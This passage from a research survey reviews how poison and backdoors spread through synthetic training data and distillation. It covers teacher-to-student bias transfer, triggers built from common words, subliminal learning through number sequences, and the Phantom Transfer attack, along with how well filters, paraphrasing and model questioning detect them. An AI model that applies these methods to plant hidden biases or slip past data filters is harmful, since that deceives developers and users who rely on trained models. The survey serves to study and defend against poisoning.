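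Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a series of models, each on the previous one's answers. Over five generations, the new attack's success rate held steady or rose, while ordinary poisoning's success rate dropped after the first generation. They report these results only as curves, and they say the mixed version may work less well in later models.

The infection rate also overstates the effect somewhat, because it includes every answer that contains the planted sentence, even when the model goes on to reject it. In one answer, the model gives the false value of *e* and immediately adds that this is really the value of pi.

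### How easy is it to notice?

A poisoned sentence can look out of place, such as one about Donald Trump in the middle of a travel itinerary, so Liang and colleagues built a detector that flags sudden jumps in perplexity within an example. It caught 87.2% of the poisoned examples when the sentence was at a random position, 45.6% when it followed a common phrase, and 29.2% when a language model had also written linking sentences around it. However, the linking sentences lowered the attack's infection rate to between 14% and 58%.

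The detector also flagged 13.6% of clean examples, so when poison is rare, most of what it flags is clean. In a set of 10,000 examples with 200 poisoned ones, it would flag about 1,390 in the hardest case, and only 58 of those would be poisoned. The researchers acknowledge that their defences are preliminary and don't work against the version with linking sentences.

They ran the detector on the first model's training data, where the poison is rare. The second developer should find it much more easily. If more than half of the synthetic answers contain one of a few nearly identical sentences, reading a couple of dozen answers or counting repeated sentences would reveal the problem. To avoid this, an attacker has to accept a much lower infection rate.

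### When the attacker can guess the prompts

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that ordinary poison rarely spreads. In its scenario, dishonest contractors contribute a few examples to a teacher model's fine-tuning data, and a second developer trains a smaller student model on the teacher's answers. The contractors want summaries of product reviews to recommend a fictitious company, Gibble. One language model writes the poisoned summaries, another rates how biased they look, and the first revises them until the advertising is subtle.

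The 9-billion-parameter teacher trained on 10,000 examples, only 25 of them (0.25%) poisoned, and then advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries. The 2-billion-parameter student did so in 76.9%. Neither model mentioned the company in other tasks, and both did about as well as clean models on a standard test, so routine testing would probably have missed the problem.

These 25 examples were nothing more elaborate than slanted answers. They spread because the attacker knew what the second developer would ask. The student's training set had 5,000 prompts from ten tasks, and 500 of them asked for review summaries. So $\pi$ was 10%, about forty times the highest share that Liang and colleagues measured in general-purpose prompts. If the teacher slanted its answers to these prompts as often as it did in testing, the infection rate was

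$$0.10 \times 0.694 \approx 6.9\%.$$

The poison's share of the data would then have grown from 0.25% in the teacher's training set (25 examples) to about 6.9% in the student's (about 350 examples). This may also explain why the student was more biased than the teacher. Results varied enough between runs that the difference between 69.4% and 76.9% could be chance, but the student was also more biased in tests with other models and other kinds of bias. In one test, the teacher suggested a meat dish in 46.8% of its recipe summaries and the student in 72.4%.

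A broader version of the attack used 50 poisoned examples drawn from all ten of the student's tasks. Almost every prompt in the student's training set was then relevant, so by the same calculation about two-thirds of the answers would have contained an advertisement. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised Gibble 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%. The student probably advertised more on new tasks because most of its training examples, across ten different tasks, contained advertisements.

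The teacher's clean data came from 20 tasks that did not overlap with the student's, so the 25 poisoned summaries were the only examples of their task in the teacher's fine-tuning data. Clean examples of the same task would probably have weakened the attack.

How far poison spreads therefore depends on what the second developer is building. A company that wants a small model for summarising reviews will mostly send reviews to the teacher model, which an attacker can easily guess. A developer of a general assistant uses such varied prompts that any one topic is rare.

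Image classifiers may be more exposed. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes an attack in which someone publishes an image generator that behaves normally for most categories but has a hidden malicious function in others. A developer who uses it to generate training pictures needs examples of every category the classifier must recognize. If these include a compromised category, the developer has to request the poisoned pictures.

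### Defences against slanted answers

Chaudhari and colleagues also checked whether the teacher's developer could have filtered out the poisoned examples. A perplexity filter would have kept them, because they were more predictable than the clean ones (average perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1). Detectors for toxic or hurtful language did not help, and a 32-billion-parameter model that rated answers for bias gave poisoned and clean examples about the same scores.

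The researchers recommend written rules for each task. For instance, the rules for review summaries could forbid suggesting other products, and those for code could list the approved libraries. A language model would check every example against the rules and send violations to a person. They did not test this approach. Checking for specific violations should be easier than looking for bias in general, but someone has to think of the right rule beforehand.

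Like Liang and colleagues, they did not examine the synthetic data. An unknown company's name in 7% of the answers would stand out in a simple word count, but a slant with no fixed wording would be harder to find. In another of their tests, poisoned models set children's poems in the United States, whatever the title. The student model did this 89% of the time, but a word count would find many different place names.

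### Training on probabilities

So far, the student has trained on text. A developer who has downloaded the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text, and they sometimes carry a backdoor that does not appear in the text.

Backdoors at first seemed to spread poorly from a poisoned model to one trained on its outputs. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six models with known backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They used each as a teacher, training students on its probabilities with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. When the trigger was present, no student complied with more than 5.7% of harmful requests. Five of the backdoors were weak even in the teachers, which complied with 10% to 37% of such requests.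 The sixth, which Rando and Tramèr had planted through dishonest ratings, worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher and 2.0% in the student.

De Muri and colleagues argue that a backdoor can fail to pass from teacher to student because of how attackers choose triggers. They usually pick rare words or strings, so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, and these hardly ever appear in Alpaca's instructions. The student is therefore trained on few, if any, examples of how the teacher responds to them.

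The researchers then built triggers from several common words that rarely appear together. Because the full combination is rare, the teacher's answers look normal. But each word appears in thousands of instructions and slightly raises the probability of the planted behaviour. The student learns these small shifts, which add up when all the words appear together.

With Alpaca, the new backdoor made the student comply with 23.9% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9% without the trigger. In another test, the attacker designed triggers for three public datasets, and the rate reached 59.9% when the developer used one of them. A backdoor that switched the student's answers to French worked 62.8% of the time with Alpaca, even though the training text was almost entirely English.

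To test their explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed all instructions containing any of the trigger words and then gradually put them back. The more they restored, the stronger the student's backdoor became. Most of the effect came from instructions that contained just one trigger word.

Some of the other results are less convincing. A Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, so most of its compliance came from a general loss of safety that a developer would notice. A Mistral student was equally unsafe with and without the trigger. The attackers also controlled the teacher's whole training process, which makes this model poisoning by Fendley and colleagues' definition. De Muri and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could do the same by poisoning a small part of the teacher's data, and they tested no defences.

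### Why probabilities reveal more than text

Suppose the teacher gives the next token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, and the student gives it $q(v)$. When the student trains on probabilities, each example adjusts its score for $v$ in proportion to

$$p(v) - q(v).$$

When the student trains on text, it sees a single token that the teacher sampled from $p$. The adjustment is proportional to $1 - q(v)$ if that token was $v$, and to $-q(v)$ otherwise. Averaged over many samples, this also comes to $p(v) - q(v)$. The text therefore contains the same signal in principle, but each sample is a very noisy measurement of it.

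Sampling noise easily hides a small change in the probability of a rare token. If one of the trigger's words raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, the developer would expect to see that token about twice in 1,000 sampled answers instead of once, and that difference could easily be chance. A student that trains on the probabilities themselves receives the 0.2% value in all 1,000 cases. Developers also often sample text in a way that favours likely tokens, as De Muri and colleagues did, which makes unlikely tokens even rarer.

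The advantage is small when the planted content is already common in the text. Chaudhari and colleagues found that using probabilities increased the student's bias by at most 4%, because most of the relevant answers already contained the advertisement.

### Text and probabilities side by side

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared training on a teacher's text with training on its probabilities. They gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger, and tried four triggers, one of them made of common words. One set of training text contained answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, and the other contained 3,000 number sequences that the teacher had continued. For each set, one student trained on the text and another on the probabilities for the same text, so only the training signal differed.

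A second group of teachers had trained on questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, including the questions the researchers later used to test the students. The table shows averages over four students, each with between about 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

| Training signal | Material | Refusals with trigger, all four triggers | Refusals, common-word trigger | Change in GPQA score (points) |
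|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 2.2% | 0.8% | – |
| Text | Number sequences | 2.1% | 1.1% | +3.2 |
| Text | Ordinary questions | 1.3% | 1.1% | +4.8 |
| Probabilities | Number sequences | 9.9% | 5.0% | +1.9 |
| Probabilities | Ordinary questions | 31.0% | 57.5% | +4.8 |

The teachers refused triggered requests almost every time, but students trained on text refused no more often than the original models. When students trained on the teachers' probabilities for ordinary questions, the common-word trigger worked 85.5% of the time in the most affected student. The same trigger had little effect after training on number sequences, which don't contain those words. This fits De Muri and colleagues' explanation. After training on the probabilities for number sequences, the two triggers made of numbers worked about 13.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.3% for the two made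 of words.

After students trained on their teachers' probabilities for ordinary questions, a rare-word trigger worked 11% to 41.5% of the time, whereas rare triggers hardly worked at all in the earlier study by De Muri and colleagues. The teachers in that study mostly had much weaker backdoors, which may explain part of the difference. Refusing a harmless request may also be easier for a student to learn than complying with a harmful one, because its safety training opposes the latter.

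The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, but the students all worded their refusals differently, so a search for the attacker's sentence would have missed them. Some students also gave a made-up reason for refusing. When the trigger was a number, for example, one reason was that the year contained a typing error. A developer could easily take these refusals for ordinary mistakes.

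The test scores suggest that text can carry some traits even when it can't carry a backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues argue that training on a test changes a teacher's output almost everywhere, while a backdoor changes it only near the trigger. The evidence from GPQA is thin, since the researchers used only 198 questions and a gain of 3.2 points is about six more correct answers. When they repeated the experiment on the smallest student with a teacher that had never trained on GPQA, the student still gained 2.0 points from number sequences alone, compared with 3.5 points when it learned from the original teacher.

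The results for that student were clearer on a test of school science. Its score rose by 6.3 points after it trained on number sequences from a teacher that had studied similar questions, and fell by 2.6 points after it trained on sequences from the ordinary teacher. The two Gemma students' scores barely changed. Most of these results come from single training runs, but other researchers have also found traits passing through unrelated data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned the effect into a deliberate attack in *Phantom Transfer*.

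### When some prompts contain the trigger

A student model can pick up a backdoor from a teacher's text if the trigger appears in some of the teacher's prompts. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in 2% of the prompts they gave a poisoned teacher. A student trained on the teacher's text then complied with 56.7% of harmful requests containing the trigger, compared with 6.7% of those without it. Training on the teacher's probabilities instead gave a similar compliance rate of 61.7% on triggered requests. When the data includes triggered prompts, the teacher writes out the planted behaviour, so the student can learn it directly instead of from small shifts in probability.

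An attacker therefore needs a way to get the trigger into someone else's prompts. Fu and colleagues assume that the trigger is an uncommon but natural word, and that developers use either public prompts or a set the attacker publishes with the teacher.

When a student trained on a poisoned teacher's outputs has a backdoor, the teacher may not be the only cause. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor in which a rare string, placed in 5% of the prompts, triggers a fixed refusal. They also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher. Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone when the string came at the end of the instruction. Only the smallest Qwen student needed the teacher. A developer who replaces a suspicious teacher but keeps the data may therefore get the same backdoor.

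Fu and colleagues focused mainly on a newer method, on-policy knowledge distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. The backdoor passed to the student even though the student never trained on anything the teacher wrote. With the trigger in 2% of prompts, the backdoor worked 89.2% of the time, more often than with either of the older methods. However, the student also complied with 15.8% of harmful requests without the trigger.

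Removing the student's harmful answers before the teacher scored them did not stop the transfer. Giving the student the same probabilities for a prompt with and without the trigger nearly stopped it. This confirms that the backdoor passes through differences in the teacher's probabilities. The researchers could prepare such pairs because they knew the trigger, which a developer usually doesn't.

Some developers use this method to make a student safer, which gives them a reason to trust the result. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used teachers that reliably refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. With 30 triggered prompts and 1,000 clean ones, the backdoor worked about 67% of the time in a student with 3 billion parameters and 50% in one with 7 billion. Without the trigger, both students complied with fewer than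 5% of harmful requests, a lower rate than before the training, so a standard safety test would have shown an improvement.

The backdoor can also appear late. With only ten triggered prompts, the smaller student showed almost no sign of it after eight passes through the data, but after sixteen it worked about 67% of the time. Students smaller than their teachers needed more than ten triggered prompts, even after sixteen passes. Luo and colleagues found that limiting how strongly the teacher's feedback could change the student delayed the backdoor in several tests but did not reliably prevent it.

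## Can generated data carry poison that no one can see in it?

A reader who knows what to look for can spot a slanted summary or a false refusal. But a student model can also acquire a preference from text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect in July 2025 and named it subliminal learning. It may explain why training on number sequences alone raised some student models' test scores in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments.

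### Numbers from a model told to love owls

In the best-known experiment, researchers give a teacher model a hidden instruction to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571 and so on. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers and their requests, without the owl instruction.

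According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* by Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues got similar results with computer code and worked solutions to mathematics problems. Teachers that had been harmful in many situations also passed on that tendency through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that teachers in later work passed on backdoors too.

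### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the parameters that teacher and student have in common. A simplified version of the argument uses $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$. Both models start from $\theta_0$. The teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta_T$, and the student then trains to reproduce the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss. The student's first step, of size $\eta$, is approximately

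$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\, \Delta_T,$$

where $J(x)$ measures how the output changes with each parameter. The overlap between the two changes is then

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T \rVert^2\big] \ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs and its $J(x)$ differ from the teacher's, and this guarantee no longer holds.

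This argument doesn't prove that any particular trait will transfer. It covers only one small training step, and the overlap may be too small to matter. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but the owl teacher differed from the student only in its instructions.

Early experiments fitted the argument. The effect almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start helps but isn't strictly necessary. They trained thousands of small students on number sequences and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students' numbers came from an unbiased model.

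| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians exclude unsuccessful runs, so typical transfer between different models was even weaker. Exceptions were rare but included a gain of 61.1 points between two models that shared neither property.

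Part of the hidden signal was how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only those frequencies, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. A developer could find such a difference by comparing the counts with those from a clean model, but could not tell from the counts alone which animal it corresponded to.

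### The same data can be harmless or harmful

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The rank of the add-on limits how many independent directions the change can take. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all the parameters were trained, and concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA.

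Five months later, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this depends on the amount of data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher told to love cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. The researchers suggest that a small add-on or a large dataset makes individual sequences harder to memorise, so the student settles on a simpler change that accounts for all of them and includes the love of cats.

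The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves. During training, the system prompt identified the student as ChatGPT. Under that prompt, up to 97.9% of the student's answers named wolves, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The prompt works much like a trigger, although nobody planted it deliberately, so a developer who tests with a different prompt could miss the preference.

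An attacker may not need a model to write anything at all. Feng and colleagues also tested a method that Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026, in which the attacker only selects from an existing set of preference data. Each item has a prompt $p$, a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. The attacker calculates how much a hidden instruction $s$, such as one to love owls, increases a model's own leaning towards the preferred answer:

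$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer. Training on the pairs with the highest $w$ can give a student the preference. A dishonest curator could therefore poison a dataset just by choosing what to keep, and a check of each item against the original source would find nothing wrong. The strength of the effect varied with the dataset and with the training. When the training held the student only loosely to its original behaviour, one public dataset had almost no effect.

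### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

Numbers are an unusual kind of training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary prose can carry a preference when its meaning stays fixed. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects as faithfully as possible. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words connected with the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases.

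The student chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a student trained on paraphrases by an unbiased teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles but only 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, and the owl result could be due to chance.

The researchers then had the dolphin teacher paraphrase 1,000 insults to dolphins, such as a sentence calling them "vicious bullies". The preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and the equivalent rise for eagles was 12.8 points. Paraphrases of the same dolphin insults by the unbiased teacher had no clear effect, so the frequent mentions of dolphins were not the cause.

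The teacher might have softened the insults slightly. A second, stronger judge rejected only 1% to 2% of the accepted paraphrases. The researchers found seven softened or reversed statements about dolphins and two about eagles among the examples it flagged. No human systematically checked the accepted paraphrases, so small differences in meaning may remain.

Paraphrasing can defend against poisoned data, but its effect depends on the model that does the rewriting. In Graf and colleagues' test, a clean model's rewriting destroyed most triggers. Gisler and colleagues found that a biased rewriter can add a preference to text that had none, though they tested this only when the model trained on the text was a copy of the rewriter.

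### Phantom Transfer

An attacker who wants to affect other companies' models needs the preference to pass between model families. Draganov and colleagues achieved this by replacing the number sequences with ordinary instructions. They told a teacher model to answer the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca as briefly as possible, and gave it a hidden instruction to love Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They generated one version of the data with Google's open model Gemma-3 and another with GPT-4.1.

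The researchers next removed every answer that seemed to hint at the target. They first searched for related words, using about 100 patterns for each target. GPT-5.1-mini, which had been told the target and how the attack worked, then rated each remaining answer three times, and any answer with a rating above zero was discarded. The result looks like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. In one of the pro-British examples, the teacher's full explanation of an API is "A software intermediary."

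Four students trained on this data and then answered 50 questions about their favourite religion, president, leader or country. The table shows how often they named the target, first for Gemma-3's data and then for GPT-4.1's.

| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% / 96% | 66% / 20% | 62% / 10% | 42% / 40% |
| Ronald Reagan | 84% / 92% | 76% / 42% | 92% / 34% | 74% / 68% |
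| Stalin | 16% / 2% | 65% / 0% | 18% / 0% | 2% / 2% |
| United Kingdom | 44% / 90% | 46% / 62% | 34% / 10% | 10% / 28% |

Students trained on equally short answers from an unbiased teacher named the target only 0.25% of the time on average, so the preference clearly passed between model families. Using the same model as teacher and student still helped with GPT-4.1's data, which had an average success rate, excluding Stalin, of 93% on GPT-4.1 and 35% on the other students. Gemma-3's data worked about as well on the other students (58%) as on Gemma-3 (63%). The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 produced poor pro-Stalin data because its safety training kept it from adopting that persona.

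The preference often spread to related answers. After training on Gemma-3's data, OLMo-2 named Catholicism in 42% of its answers and some form of Christianity in 92%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the same tendency for favourite colours in experiments with number data.

The attack is not reliable for every target. In another test with 30 public figures and 10,000 examples for each, Gemma-3 models of three sizes learned to favour Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela. Even in the largest model, the increase was below 10 points for 19 of the 30, and zero for George Orwell and Pablo Picasso. The attack tended to work better for people the model already admired.

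The poisoned students also lost general ability, which a developer might notice. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 23% and 36% after training on Gemma-3's poisoned data, compared with 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean data. The loss was smaller with GPT-4.1's data.

### How well did the filters really do?

Draganov and colleagues then tried to clean the Gemma-3 data. The filter with the most information, a language model given details of the target, the teacher and the method, flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Another filter, which looked for words that were unusually frequent compared with a clean copy of the dataset, flagged at most 5.4%. These rates are no better than false alarms, since a judge given less information flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. Both kinds of filter did catch every example of a standard backdoor.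 In another test, GPT-5, given a description of a code in which flower names stood for multiple-choice answers, found all 1,035 examples that used the code.

The low detection rate is less surprising because the attackers had already used GPT-5.1-mini, the model that later served as the judge, to remove anything it could easily recognise. A different judge might do better. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that language models and people can often identify the target by reading the data.

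The few examples that the judge flagged suggest what a judge might notice. Asked for two liquids, the pro-Britain teacher named tea and rain. The pro-Catholic teacher gave Latin as the language of the first printing press, and the pro-Stalin teacher generated the password "Vostok77".

The most effective general defence was to have GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named each target after different treatments of the data. The last column gives the average over all four students and four targets.

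| Treatment of the data | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin | UK | Average, all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 66% | 59% | 36% | 55.7% |
| Removal of unusually frequent words, with clean data for comparison | 84% | 68% | 57% | 34% | 52.8% |
| Judge that knows the attack | 68% | 46% | 55% | 32% | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 32% | 22% | 52% | 35.9% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 34% | 0% | 36% | – |

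Paraphrasing made the attack much weaker but did not stop it. It cut the average success rate by about a third and reduced success with Reagan from 78% to 24%, which is still far above the rate for clean data. The researchers call the reductions from paraphrasing and the informed judge marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing appeared to strengthen the attack for the United Kingdom, from 36% to 52%, but this may well be noise, because the figures come from single training runs and about 50 answers each. A broader count that also accepted Ireland fell from 52% to 40%. The broader count can't be lower than the narrow one on the same set of answers, so the two results after paraphrasing, 40% and 52%, must come from different samples. The gap between them gives some idea of how much the results vary between samples.

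The classifier in the last row was trained on real poison for these four targets, which no defender would have. It identified the right category only 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but it completely stopped the attack for Stalin.

### A dataset made entirely of poison

In the main experiments, every example came from the biased teacher. Filtering is therefore very unlikely to help, because a filter could remove nine-tenths of the examples and all the rest would still be poisoned. It can help only if it happens to remove the examples with the strongest signal, as the classifier may have done for Stalin.

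In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success depended on the poison's share of the data, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. Diluting the data with trusted examples can therefore weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues, however, found that their backdoors depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

The effect also depended on the kind of prompt. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor, with no clean data mixed in, Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time. The rate stayed below 20% when the prompts gave the teacher less freedom in its answers.

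The assumption behind the main results holds when a developer has one untrusted model write an entire fine-tuning set, and such sets are common. A contractor who adds a few hundred examples to a large dataset could not reproduce those results. Draganov and colleagues tested only very short answers, and they did not test other kinds of training such as reinforcement learning.

### Asking the finished model

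If the data looks clean, a developer can still question the trained model. Draganov and colleagues asked four student models poisoned in favour of Reagan a few general questions, such as what their favourite thing was and where their loyalty lay. GPT-5 reviewed the answers and flagged a problem in every test of all four, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. But it rarely identified the problem. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of tests of GPT-4.1, 30% of tests of Gemma-3, and no tests of the other two.

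Questioning was much less reliable against a version of the attack that used a trigger. The researchers had one biased teacher reword the prompts and another write the answers, so that a model would favour Catholicism when a conversation touched on Reagan. Half of the 50,000 examples were clean. The trained models favoured Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and somewhat more often when it mentioned the United States.

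GPT-5 detected a problem in 80% of tests of the triggered Gemma-3 model but in no more than 20% of tests of the other three, compared with 10% for the clean model. GPT-5's answers never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model at length, gave models poisoned by plain and triggered attacks about the same scores as the clean model.

### A direction inside the model

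There are two main explanations for hidden transfer. One concerns a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, known as a steering vector, can push the output towards a topic or mood. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the hidden instruction affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. They measured the two as

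$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_1(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big],$$

where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the model's activations before and after training, $x$ is a prompt, and $s$ is the system prompt, with or without the trait. During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's.

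The vectors also seem to cause the effect. When the researchers cancelled $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while the teacher was writing numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Cancelling $v_{\text{student}}$ in a finished student removed more than half of its preference. They found a similar pattern with code and paraphrases. The vectors also helped predict which preferences would transfer. Steering did not make the original Qwen model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to prefer those animals either.

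A vector that represents a love of cats also shifts which numbers a model chooses, but the shift differs from model to model. This would explain why number sequences rarely pass a trait from one model family to another. In one test, OLMo's vectors made number sequences from Qwen harder to predict.

Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete, because the student's vector accounts for only part of Qwen's preference for cats. They also reported that the effect needs LoRA and a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter, but Feng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues have since produced it without either.

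### Associations that models share

Draganov and colleagues offer the second explanation. Their attack works across model families, so it can't depend only on one model's quirks. They suspect that all language models learn similar associations in pretraining, such as between Britain and a certain tone or choice of words. A teacher model that favours Britain would use such words slightly more often, and another model would pick up the pattern. This fits the findings that the attack works better with open-ended prompts, which leave more room for choice, and that readers can often identify the target. Paraphrasing would then weaken the signal by changing some of the words, but wouldn't remove the associations entirely.

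The researchers also tried to reproduce their attack with steering vectors and failed. They steered a small Gemma-3 teacher towards Catholicism and other targets, and left its answers unfiltered. Many of the answers were openly religious, such as one that gave admiring "God's creation" as a reason to visit a zoo. Yet students trained on this text named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time in most tests, and never more than 26%. Using a larger teacher did not help, nor did steering at other depths in the model.

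Open praise worked less well than answers with nearly all the praise removed, which the researchers say they find confusing. They tried only one way of constructing the vectors, so the failure doesn't rule out the first explanation. The two explanations may also describe different effects, one that passes between copies of a model through almost any output and another that passes between model families through faint traces of meaning. GPT-4.1's data, which worked on every family but best on GPT-4.1, may have had both effects.

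If the signal is a direction inside the model, a developer may be able to read it there. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify the trait from the student's LoRA add-on, without access to the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead uses an automated search for text to recover the trait from the data.

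## Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

A developer who suspects that some training data is poisoned could add more clean data. This helps if the attack needs a certain share of the training set, but not if it needs only a certain number of examples. Researchers have found evidence of both kinds of attack. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 250 web documents, regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. Rando and Tramèr, however, had to poison about 5% of their preference data, and the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer* also depended on the poison's share.

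### What each rule would cost an attacker

For Souly and colleagues' smallest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens. Matching that share in a crawl of a trillion tokens would take about 21,000 documents. At the 0.13% inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try about 16 million pages to get that many documents included, compared with 190,000 pages for 250 documents. A 5% share would be 50 billion tokens, which no outsider could plant.

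In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needed barely changed with the size of the fine-tuning set. They fine-tuned models on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, some of which paired harmful questions containing a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure". After about 50 such examples, Llama models complied with up to about 80% of new harmful questions that contained the trigger, while GPT-3.5 tended to write "Sure" and stop. Those 50 examples were 5% of the smallest set and 0.5% of the largest. If the same number is enough for a set of 50,000, one contractor could write all the poisoned examples. If an attack instead needed 5% of the set, it would take 2,500.

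Earlier training on clean data doesn't seem to protect a model either. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on the same poisoned data after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. With the learning rate held constant, the backdoor worked well after four poisoned batches in all three cases.

The evidence that preference poisoning needs a fixed share of the data is weaker than it looks. Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure comes from a single dataset, so it doesn't show whether an attacker would need 5% of a dataset ten times larger or the same 2,100 or so conversations.

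Sometimes neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share predicts well how often an attack succeeds. Hu and colleagues planted 50,000 documents with a rare-string trigger in the training data of three models, with a different amount of clean text for each. Acting as an agent, the smallest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 0.6% of requests, the middle one for 20.8% and the largest for 0.8%. The poisoned share fell steadily from 0.07% for the smallest model to 0.01% for the largest. These were single runs, and three runs of the largest model at a share of 0.1% gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0%, so much of the difference between models may be chance.

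### Poison that needs clean data

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data had no effect until they added clean data. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

The researchers adapted the owl experiment. They told the teacher, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model, without the German instruction, continued lists for users with other names or no name. After filtering, no training example contained a German word. The researchers trained copies of the model on different mixtures and asked them everyday questions, such as what their favourite colour was.

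| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | German answers when the user is Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
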